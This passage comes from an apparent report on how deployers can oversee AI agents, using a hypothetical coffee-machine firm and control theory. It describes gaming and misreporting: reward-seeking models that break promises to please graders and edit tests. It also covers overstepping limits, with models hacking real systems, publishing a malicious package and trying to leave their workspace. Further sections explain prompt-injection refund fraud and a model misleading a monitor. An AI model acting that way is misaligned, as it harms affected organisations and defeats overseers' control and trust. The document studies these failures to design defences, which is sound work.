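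Baum and colleagues propose a more formal version, a "normative agenda" that includes the rules the person in charge sets beforehand, values, and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back. The person revises the agenda after reviewing the logs. Their argument is philosophical, and OpenAI is describing its own practice, so neither provides evidence that this works better than other arrangements.

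The compromise is most convincing when people can accept or reject the agent's work before it has any effect. A programmer can reject bad code that an agent wrote in a separate copy, however the agent produced it. But sometimes the agent's method can do damage, which makes the compromise less convincing. The deletion at PocketOS was a step towards fixing a login problem, so a rule that left methods to the agent would have permitted it.

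A result can also look right when the method was wrong. In Passi and Singh's fruit-fly case, a reviewer with authority only over the result would have missed the agent's shortcut. Where nobody can check a result independently, the method is part of the evidence for it, so people have to examine both.

Refunds raise a different problem, because no single payment seems large enough to need a person's decision. If the agent misreads one clause and applies that misreading to hundreds of customers, the firm has in effect adopted a policy that nobody chose. People therefore need authority over the total and pattern of payments, as well as over the largest individual payments.

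People also need to know the consequences of a decision. A hospital manager deciding whether to use the sepsis program would need to know how many patients it misses, but the teams of agents were less likely than a single agent to have tested the complete program. Giving someone authority over the decision does little good unless somebody is also responsible for producing that information.

A deployer should therefore limit an agent's discretion according to what an action can affect, regardless of whether the action looks like a method or a result. An agent doing an uncertain task can then have both more discretion and more oversight. The coffee-machine firm's engineers could let the agent try any commands on a copy of the database that has no connection to the live system. They could then have a separate program check that no orders or customers are missing, and decide for themselves whether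 to run the commands on the live data.

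## Do measured results, rules and trained values control an AI agent?

The coffee-machine firm's plan for database changes uses two of Ouchi's three kinds of control. Keeping the agent on a copy of the database is behaviour control, and counting the orders and customers afterwards is outcome control. The third kind, clan control, works through shared values and matters whenever the agent meets a situation that neither the limits nor the count covers. All three have some effect on AI agents, but each depends on a condition that managers of people could often take for granted and that agents don't always meet.

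### Tests and scores

A deployer uses outcome control on an agent by testing it or scoring its finished work, for example by counting how many invoices went to the right account. Ouchi argues that outcome control requires a manager to be able to measure the desired result fairly precisely. With an agent, the deployer also needs some assurance that the agent is pursuing the result and not just a good score.

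Human workers chase scores too, but AI models can learn to do so from their training. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking.

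Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader acts just like one that aims to do the job. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models information in which the grader's preferences conflicted with the developers'. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on a large set of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only the preferences, so the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt,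 or recognise a test and give the answer that looks best.

The copies then worked on a coding task. They had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but they needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
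| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise 87% of the time before it saw any documents, and about as often after it learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. Learning that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped it from breaking the promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and leaders, while their choices between users and leaders changed comparatively little.

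These figures don't show how often a released product would break a promise, because released models normally have safety training. They also come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The comparison between early and late versions is more reliable than any single figure, since both versions learned from the same documents. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks its results wrongly indicated that a model trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader.

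Rewarding a model for cheating seems to make the problem worse. Redwood Research trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, and it learned to pass by editing the tests. On a test of coding style unrelated to this trick, the average gap in favour of the grader then rose from 33 to 86 points. The increase was smaller for a second model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

After training, models also sometimes try to score well on a test instead of doing the task. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test that a setup error had made impossible. The model persistently tried to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This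 set off a security alert but did no damage.

A good score can therefore mean that the agent did the work, that it found another way to score well, or that it behaves well only where it expects somebody to check. Suppose the coffee-machine firm judged its refund agent by how few customers complained. The agent could get an excellent score by paying every claim. If the firm also measured total payouts, the agent could do well on both measures by refusing the customers least likely to complain.

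Outcome control remains useful when doing well on the measure requires doing the job. The firm could take a sample of invoices and compare the agent's headings with ones that a bookkeeper has chosen separately and stored where the agent cannot read or change them. The agent then has no obvious way to score well except by choosing the right headings. The o3 results suggest that accurate measurement can strongly influence a reward-seeking model, since the late version mostly kept its promise when it had learned that the grader favoured honesty. But the firm has to keep measuring during live work, because the agent may behave well only while it is being tested.

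### Rules, permissions and logs

Behaviour control of an agent uses written rules, permissions and logs. An agent has to read a rule and apply it, whereas software enforces a permission whatever the agent decides. A log records what the agent did. Ouchi's conditions for behaviour control are that managers know which steps lead to the right result and that workers accept direction. An agent may accept direction and still misjudge whether a rule applies.

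In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The model had to get into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. According to them, there was no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open.

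In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing all this as a simulation. But when Anthropic showed the evidence to other copies of the model one piece at a time, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the systems were real at only 1% of its steps.

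Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In replays of the incident, stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention that possibility but did not significantly change its actions. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. In 22% of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

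In another set of replays, Anthropic tested a rule directly by adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It varied how many steps the model took between reading the reminder and reaching the decision.

| Steps between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The replays began after the attack had started, so the same rule might have worked better in the original instructions. The result is still worrying for a deployer who writes the rules once and then leaves an agent to work for hours. The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

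The other incidents show different ways for a rule to fail. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name was similar to the fictional company's. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a clearer rule might have prevented this incident. An internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but this may have been luck, because it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays.

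A rule that let the research model stop worked better. The model's original target had shut down partway through the exercise, so it could not complete its task. Anthropic changed the instructions to say that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays with the new instructions, starting from the point where the target shut down, the model always gave up within four steps. Contingency theorists expected people to pass difficult cases to a supervisor without much encouragement, but a deployer may have to write this option into an agent's instructions.

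During the incidents, the models were carrying out cyberattacks on instruction and without their normal safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But when Anthropic simulated software and data-engineering tasks that no model could complete within its permitted workspace, Mythos 5 tried to leave the workspace in 59% of runs. A newer model, Mythos 5.1, never tried to. Anthropic is assessing its own products, but METR has begun an independent investigation.

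Permissions do not depend on how the agent interprets its situation. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. But people have to set permissions correctly, and permissions can't block access that the task needs. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access, and a few of them used it against real systems.

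Logs are only useful if somebody examines them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the earliest incident, a break-in in January 2026. The evidence went unnoticed until August, although the models had not tried to hide anything. A wider search covered about 481 million records, and a first scan passed 9.2 million of those to an AI model for closer review.

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions can help. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AISI study, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected. Deployers should therefore not rely on readable reasoning as the main evidence that an agent followed the rules.

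Behaviour control still suits tasks whose steps the deployer knows and software can enforce. At the coffee-machine firm, the invoice agent only needs to read invoices and write to one part of the accounts, so the firm can block everything else. The database agent is harder to control this way because its job requires permission to change tables. The firm can still use software to block any live change that hasn't first run successfully on the copy, so the agent can't skip that step by deciding it doesn't apply.

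### Training on values

Ouchi's clan control is for work that managers can neither prescribe nor measure well, such as that of doctors and nurses, whose long training certifies their integrity as well as their skills. Developers of AI agents try to instil values through training, and deployers choose among the finished models, partly by their evaluation results. Some developers publish the values they aim for. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how their models should behave and whose instructions should take priority. Deployers can learn from these documents what the developer intended, but the model may have learned something different.

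Clan control works only if members hold the organisation's values even when nobody is checking. Ouchi distinguishes compliance, where people follow orders because they have agreed to, from internalisation, where they believe in the organisation's aims. Compliance is enough for control by rules, but a clan needs internalisation because it monitors its members only weakly and can drift far from those aims before anyone corrects it.

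The late version of o3 behaved like an employee who merely complies. This shows why it is hard to confirm that training on values has worked, since a model that has internalised honesty can get the same score as one that expects the evaluator to reward honesty. It doesn't show that such training fails, because this version of o3 had no safety training. Scoring a model's answers to teach it values may have the same weakness, because the model may learn what the scorer rewards. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier research in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when a model was more aware of its graders.

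Human socialisation also produces people who only pretend to share their employer's values. But a trainee doctor spends years among colleagues who see how the trainee treats patients on a bad night, when no examiner is present. Xian and colleagues point out that a model's development includes no genuine human experience, so it is risky to assume that familiar words such as "honest" lead to familiar behaviour. Agents do avoid one problem Ouchi saw in clans, where newcomers take a long time to absorb the values. Every copy of a model starts with the same training, so a deployer can add fifty agents without weakening the shared values, but replacing the model changes the values of all the agents at once.

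Some evidence suggests that trained values last. When Højmark and colleagues tried to train gpt-oss-120b to put users first, the model often reverted in early attempts to OpenAI's order of priority, which places the company's policies above users' requests. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. Its newer models also did better in a simulated version of the hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

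Those percentages are probably higher than they would be in normal work, because the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It is therefore unclear how much of the remaining problem comes from their values and how much from their judgement of whether the harm was real. In either case, the harm would be real if a model mistook a real system for a simulated one.

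Other evidence suggests that a model can state a value and then justify acting against it. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then found reasons to fix prices in a simulated business. Selecting models by evaluation also has limits, since Anthropic's checks before release did not predict misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's. The company had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A deployer usually knows less about a model than its developer, and is unlikely to anticipate every such combination.

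Values therefore work better as a supplement to other controls than as a replacement for them. The coffee-machine firm can rely on them for things it can't easily specify or score, such as how kindly the agent refuses a refund or whether it listens fairly to a confused customer. Mistakes of this kind usually do little harm, and the firm can correct them. The case for relying on values is weakest where a single lapse would be serious, even if Ouchi would have recommended a clan for that kind of work.

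### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

Agents also have a weakness with no close parallel among human workers, known as prompt injection. A language model receives both its deployer's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and has to work out which parts to follow. An attacker can try to misuse the agent by putting an instruction in an email, web page or invoice that the agent will read.

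Suppose a customer's refund request includes a sentence telling the firm's AI agent that a manager has already approved a full refund. An employee could also be fooled by a forged approval, but would see that this one came from the person asking for the money. The agent may treat the sentence as an instruction from the firm. If it does, other customers can copy the wording.

Planted instructions can get around each of Ouchi's controls. A false instruction can look like a new rule or an exception to an old one, and an agent with good values may follow it to help the firm. Measured results may not reveal the problem, because a few fraudulent refunds barely change the monthly average. Developers can train models to give planted instructions less authority than the deployer's, but this again depends on the model recognising the situation correctly.

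Xian and colleagues note that systems of several agents are considerably easier to manipulate than a single model, because one faulty component can affect the rest. Anthropic's assessment reports a more encouraging result from a different kind of test. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, agents could find a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack. None of the eight production models tested attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The notes described a method and did not pose as orders from the deployer, so the test is better evidence of how agents respond to temptation than of how they respond to deception.

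The most dependable protection against planted instructions is a limit that the agent cannot lift, whatever it reads. If the refund agent's payment login only allows refunds of up to $200, the forged approval cannot get a customer $2,000. It can still get them $150, so the firm also needs to look for unusual numbers of small refunds. An agent that only reads invoices and suggests a heading is much safer, because a planted instruction can do little more than change the suggested heading.

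### Using several controls together

A deployer can combine several controls. Permissions can contain an agent that ignores a rule, a check of the results can reveal a mistake that the permissions allowed, and trained values may prevent harm that nobody foresaw. Studies of human workers have reached different conclusions about whether controls strengthen each other's effect on average performance, but a deployer who wants to prevent rare disasters needs one control to work when another fails.

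Anthropic checked afterwards which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The automatic checker in its coding agent, which reviews each action before it runs, would have blocked the attacks by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 but missed most of what the research model did. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards caught the research model and Opus 4.7. They missed Mythos 5 because its repeated claims that the environment was simulated led the monitor to treat it as simulated too. Together, the two kinds of monitor would have caught all three, although the reasoning monitors could have reported the research model's attack only after it had begun.

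Mythos 5 misled a monitor, which also shows when controls are likely to fail together. If a monitor relies on the agent's own account, an error in that account can cause both the agent and the monitor to fail. A planted instruction can do the same if both read the document that contains it. Using the same model as agent and monitor increases the risk. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) cites reviews of large deployments that warn of such shared failures.

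Controls can also rely on the same false assumption. In the hacking exercises, the instructions said there was no internet access, and Anthropic ran the models without their usual safeguards because it believed the exercise was isolated. When the isolation failed, the instructions were misleading and it was dangerous to run the models without those safeguards. The coffee-machine firm would face a similar problem if it stopped reviewing database changes because the agent worked only on a copy, and somebody then connected the copy to the live system.

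Tests before and after deployment may overlap more than they seem to. If a developer trains a model to do well on a certain kind of evaluation, and the deployer then uses similar evaluations to choose the model and audit its work, a reward-seeking model could pass at every stage. Impossible tasks strain several controls at once, because an agent that can't finish honestly has a reason both to break a rule and to produce a result that only looks right. UK AISI's failed test and Anthropic's exercises both involved impossible tasks. Giving the agent the option to give up is therefore a valuable control in its own right.

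Combined controls are more convincing when they depend on different information and mechanisms. After its own incident, UK AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. For refunds, the coffee-machine firm could keep the payment limit, compare total payouts with the bank's records instead of the agent's summary, and have an employee read some of the customers' original messages. The payment limit might not catch a misread clause in the refund policy, but the error would show up in the bank's records if it cost enough, and the employee might notice it sooner.

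## Classifying the task before choosing the oversight

A payment limit suits refunds because payments are hard to recover. A comparison with the bank's records is useful because one misreading can affect many claims, and a look at customers' original messages is useful because the agent reads messages written by strangers. A deployer needs similar facts about every other task before choosing controls for it. Contingency theory suggests asking how predictable the work is, and safety guidance suggests asking how much damage a mistake could do.

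### Splitting the job into actions

"Handling refunds" is too broad a task to rate as a whole. The agent reads a message, looks up the order, decides whether the policy covers the claim, writes a reply and sends the money. Looking up an order changes nothing, but money sent to a fraudster is usually lost. With a single rating for the whole job, the firm would either waste time checking look-ups or check payments too little.

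The list should include everything the agent's tools and permissions make possible, even actions nobody expects. At PocketOS, the agent did damage by deleting a storage volume, which its access token happened to allow. A list based on the agent's assignment would have left this out, because the assignment was routine work in the staging environment.

Several harmless actions can also add up to a harmful one. Suppose one agent extracts exam grades from job applications, a second turns them into scores and a third sorts the list. No agent rejects anyone, but together they largely decide who gets an interview. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), linked systems of this kind, including agents, count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual case. A deployer can apply the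 same principle in its own classification by rating each action first and then the whole sequence.

### Seven ratings and where to get them

| Property | Question | Main source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | How many cases do the usual rules not cover? | A sample of past cases |
| Known method | Is there a reliable way to settle those cases? | Experienced staff deciding the same cases separately |
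| Measurable result | Can somebody tell afterwards whether the result was right? | Two reviewers judging the same finished work |
| Size of harm | How much damage could a mistake do, once or many times over? | Past incidents and expert judgement |
| Reversibility | How fully and cheaply can somebody undo the action? | A practice attempt to undo it |
| Time to intervene | How long does a person have before the damage is done? | Timed trial runs |
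| Untrusted material | Can outsiders write anything the agent reads? | A map of where its information comes from |

The first two properties come from Perrow and the third from Ouchi. Rating each property "low", "medium" or "high" with a one-sentence reason is usually precise enough, but each rating can be wrong for a different reason.

Past records tend to understate exceptions. If the coffee-machine firm checks 300 old invoices and finds that the written rules settle every one, the true rate of exceptions could still be 1%, or three a day at 300 invoices a day. At that rate, about one in twenty samples of 300 would contain no exceptions. Records also hide the cases that staff settled from memory, such as the trade-fair invoice, which appears in the books as an ordinary marketing cost. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) warn that what a company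 has written down can differ greatly from what its people do. The firm should therefore ask the bookkeepers how they decided some of the invoices that look ordinary.

To find out whether a method exists for deciding doubtful refunds, the firm could give two experienced employees the same claims and have them decide without conferring. The overall rate of agreement can mislead, because two employees who each approved 95% of claims at random would still agree on about 90% of them (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). The firm would learn more from the claims that at least one of them declined. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision was right, since both employees may have believed the same dishonest customer.

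Past incidents are a poor guide to rare disasters, since a firm that has never lost a customer table has no record of how much damage that does. Its engineers can instead work out the worst damage an agent could do with each permission. It is also easy to underestimate a mistake by rating it as a single event when an agent would repeat it. Five mistaken $40 refunds a day would cost the firm $12,000 in sixty days.

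The best way to test whether an action can be reversed is to try reversing it. The firm could restore a backup onto a spare machine, time the process and count the missing orders. But restoring the data may not reverse the consequences. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a change can be hard to reverse if it triggers later obligations, such as when an agent enters into a contract or makes a sale. Even an easily reversible mistake will stay in place if nobody notices it.

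To judge whether a person could intervene in time, the firm needs to run a trial that measures how quickly the action does its damage and how quickly someone would notice, understand and stop it. It should measure the response time on an ordinary night as well as during a working day, because an engineer who can respond in two minutes at her desk may take hours when she is asleep.

IMDA recommends rating exposure to untrusted material by taint tracing, in which the deployer maps the system's workflows and follows outside data through them. The tracing should continue past the first step, because outside data can enter later. The firm's database agent, for example, takes requests only from engineers, but the order records it reads may include delivery notes that customers typed.

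### Mistakes that affect all the ratings

IMDA includes the agent's level of autonomy among the factors that make mistakes more likely. This is reasonable for assessing a finished deployment, but a deployer who is still choosing the oversight can reason in a circle. If the firm rates refunds as low risk because a supervisor approves them, it could then use that rating to justify removing the supervisor. The ratings should therefore assume that nobody is checking. They can still count limits that software enforces, such as the $200 cap on refunds, because those limits change what the action can do.

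The people who rate a task may want a particular rating. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Some described censoring themselves and reducing the scope of projects before they involved the compliance unit. This is good if the agent loses a dangerous permission, but bad if only the description changes. Six interviews can't show how common either outcome is, but they are a reason to have someone outside the project check the ratings.

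Adding up the seven ratings would hide important differences between tasks. Suppose 1 is the safest score and 3 the most dangerous. A task with six 1s and a 3 for size of harm totals 9, and so does a task with five 1s and two 2s. The first could put the firm out of business, while the second has two mild problems.

### Rating the firm's three tasks

The table rates the action in each task that has the most serious consequences. The ratings assume that no person checks the work.

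| | Recording an invoice | Paying or declining a refund | Changing the live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Few | Some | Many |
| Known method | Yes, in the bookkeepers' rules | For clear claims, but not for doubtful ones | In part: engineers know safe precautions but not the exact commands |
| Measurable result | Mostly: a bookkeeper can choose a heading separately and compare | In part: the amount is clear, but the customer's honesty often isn't | In part: software can count orders, but other effects may appear later |
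| Size of harm | Low | Low for one claim, higher if repeated | Very high |
| Reversibility | High, with one correcting entry | High for a wrong refusal, low for a payment to a fraudster | Low: a restore takes hours and loses recent orders |
| Time to intervene | Days, until someone uses the cost report | None once the money has gone | Seconds |
| Untrusted material | Some: suppliers write the invoices | A lot: customers write the messages and supply the photographs | Little, apart from customers' text in the records |

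These tasks can't be put in a single ranking from safest to most dangerous, because database changes are worst for harm and speed but refunds are the easiest for an outsider to manipulate. The refund column also combines two actions, refusing a refund and paying one, that the firm could rate separately.

The ratings describe the tasks, and agents can fail at work that people find easy, so a low rating for exceptions doesn't replace a trial with the agent. If the agent misreads one in ten invoices from a particular supplier, the firm should treat that supplier's invoices as exceptions, even if they look ordinary to a bookkeeper.

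### A matrix of ambiguity and risk

A deployer could also start from a published scheme. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, classifies tasks by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer, and risk, meaning how serious and how hard to reverse a wrong decision would be. Its examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than fifty AI agents.

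| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One NZ | Recommended arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Selecting groups of customers for a marketing campaign | The AI acts, and a person watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | The AI acts within fixed limits, and people handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Suggesting ideas for a campaign | People and the AI develop the goal together, and people monitor the work |
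| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | People decide, with analysis from the AI |

A routine task can still be risky. Looking up the price of a phone plan follows a known method, has few exceptions and gives an answer that anyone can check. But One NZ's leaders decided that the company must never give a customer a wrong price, and they used this rule to choose which customer interactions an agent could handle without a person. An agent with one outdated price could quote it to everyone who asked about that plan.

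Campaign ideas are uncertain but harmless as long as the agent only drafts them. Nobody can write out the steps to a good idea, and two marketers may disagree about whether they have found one, but a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to read and reject it. One NZ's marketing teams are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which MIT CISR describes as a move from low-risk to high-risk decisions. The ideas are no more uncertain than before, but a bad one could now reach customers.

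Contingency theory and safety practice both recommend fixed rules and close checking for pricing, and broad freedom for generating campaign ideas. They conflict over work that is both uncertain and dangerous, where MIT CISR agrees with safety practice and gives the decision to people.

The matrix is quick to use, but "ambiguity" combines several of the seven properties. A doubtful refund claim and an unfamiliar database change would both count as highly ambiguous. The firm can check the database change afterward by counting the orders to see whether any are missing, but it may never learn whether the customer told the truth. This difference matters to a deployer choosing between checking results and checking methods. The matrix also leaves out exposure to untrusted material.

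MIT CISR developed the matrix from 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, but did not compare companies that followed it with companies that didn't. The One NZ cases rely on an interview with the company's chief AI and data officer and on material that One NZ approved. Their results, such as a 60% cut in the time needed to select customer groups, show that the agents were useful but not that the oversight was right. The interviews are reasonable evidence that executives find the two questions helpful.

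### A framework that includes available knowledge

Marx and colleagues designed their framework for manufacturing. They rate a problem on whether it is routine, how severe the consequences are, how clear the goals are and how many solutions are possible. They also ask what knowledge the company has in a form the AI can use. This includes descriptions of the world (past data, facts about products, and predictions) and guidance on what to do (procedures and rules about what is allowed). The ratings determine whether the AI acts largely alone, shares the work with people or only assists them, and where someone should control the decision or its execution.

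The first example is a company that checks the paint on car parts. The company has thousands of labelled examples, the goal is clear, the only choices are to accept or reject a part, and mistakes are forgivable. The AI therefore decides and sorts the parts by itself. When a new kind of part arrives, the AI still decides, but a person checks its work and the corrections help improve the model.

The second example is choosing where to build a factory. The goal is measurable, but the situation is new, there are many possible locations, and a mistake would be very expensive. Marx and colleagues would let an AI screen locations if the company has written down its selection criteria, but would leave the decision to people.

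The question about knowledge is the framework's main advantage over the MIT CISR matrix. Like Galbraith's account of uncertainty, it can show that a task, such as the trade-fair invoice, needs better information instead of more supervision.

The framework has less evidence behind it than the matrix. It comes from a position paper, and its two examples, both problems the researchers had recently observed in companies, illustrate the idea but don't test it. The researchers also suggest that future systems could notice when a problem goes beyond their knowledge and hand control back to people. This would help, but deployers can't rely on it, because an agent that mistakes a new case for a familiar one will not ask for help.

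### Official guidance on agents

IMDA's framework is the most detailed official guidance covered here on rating an agent's tasks. It lists factors that make a mistake worse, including access to sensitive data, whether the agent can change data or only read them, and whether its actions can be reversed. It separately lists factors that make a mistake more likely, including the complexity of the task, exposure to outside systems, and reliance on an outside supplier whose agent the deployer can't fully inspect. The list, which IMDA says is not exhaustive, has no separate factor for whether anybody can measure the result. A deployer who used only this list could identify a dangerous task without learning which controls would work on it.

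IMDA also describes how Dayos, a business software company, classified the requests that employees send to its IT department. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, with an audit every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software.

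The three questions produced a usable classification, and Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show that the tiers are correct. Password resets are a doubtful choice for the lowest tier. An administrator can reset a password again, but if the first request came from an attacker posing as an employee, nobody can take back any files the attacker has copied. Asking about untrusted material would have revealed this problem.

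In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also begun work on agents. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported in February that the programme would develop technical standards and guidance. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST asked for comments by 9 March on topics including human supervision and rules for when an agent should refer a decision to a person. NIST was still collecting views at that stage, so it did not yet offer a classification that deployers could use.

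### How EU law classifies AI systems

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by what they are for and where people use them. A system can be high-risk under Annex I if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

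According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the list in Annex III is exhaustive, and a system's intended purpose alone determines whether it falls under the list. Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from the list, nor is a system included because of the number of exceptions in the work or the existence of a known method. The guidelines would not be binding even in their final form.

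Whether a task is routine matters mainly because of an exemption. A provider can argue that a system with a listed use is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of sorting documents into set categories. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

None of the coffee-machine firm's three tasks appears to be high-risk under these rules. Database changes do not seem to fall under critical infrastructure, because McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* says that category covers only AI that is meant to be a safety component and meets further conditions. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. However, using the agent to choose which job applicants to interview would fall in a listed area, even if the agent applied the same three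 criteria to everyone. The firm could also take on the legal duties of a provider by giving the agent this new purpose, as the European Commission warns.

Uncertainty affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

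Article 14 does not quantify these requirements. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the Act sets no precise values for the measures that overseers monitor, such as fairness, so deployers have to define acceptable ranges themselves. He also argues that every AI application needs some oversight, whatever its level of risk, because any application can be flawed or get worse over time.

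The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Guidance that still gives the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027 is out of date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated since the change, attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards.

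Even after those dates, the firm can't use its legal classification to measure danger. The high-risk rules would not apply to its agent even if the agent could delete the customer database as well as read it. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may still require the firm to take care of its customers' records.

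## Choosing where and how to check the work

A task's ratings rule out some forms of oversight. A database command that can do damage in seconds needs a check before it runs, but a wrong invoice heading can wait for an audit because nobody relies on it for days. Most tasks need more than one form of oversight, since each form fails in a different way.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Restricting an agent's permissions is a good way to prevent actions that the task doesn't require and that could do serious or irreversible harm. It also suits agents that read a lot of untrusted material, because instructions planted in that material can't remove the restrictions.

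Passi and Singh divide steering into configuration, which sets boundaries such as the folders an agent can open, and guidance on how to work within them. A boundary is dependable only if the agent can't change it. They describe an agent built by the company Sakana AI to run scientific experiments under a time limit. When experiments took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

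In one small experiment, the computational biology team that Passi and Singh observed compared two levels of written guidance for an agent. The agent did slightly worse with a minimal prompt, which gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, but it cost more to run with a maximal prompt, which added intermediate steps and file conventions. Writing down the steps also requires someone to know them in advance. This is reasonable for invoices, which the bookkeepers' rules already cover, but not for a database change that nobody has made before.

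Many rules can't become permissions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the controls built into the product. An automatic count found a matching control for only 16.6% of the rules, and even this was too high, because only about 35% of the matches agreed with human reviewers' labels. A permission can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because it doesn't examine what a file contains. Similarly, the coffee-machine firm can cap a refund at $200 but can't set a permission to refund only honest customers.

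People also loosen limits that get in their way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users let its coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". That permission covers almost any program the agent could write. OpenAI's user guide, *Auto-review*, recommends first adjusting the boundary when too many ordinary actions need review, for example by giving the agent a narrow scratch folder. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI similarly manages network access by allowing expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

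### Asking a person first

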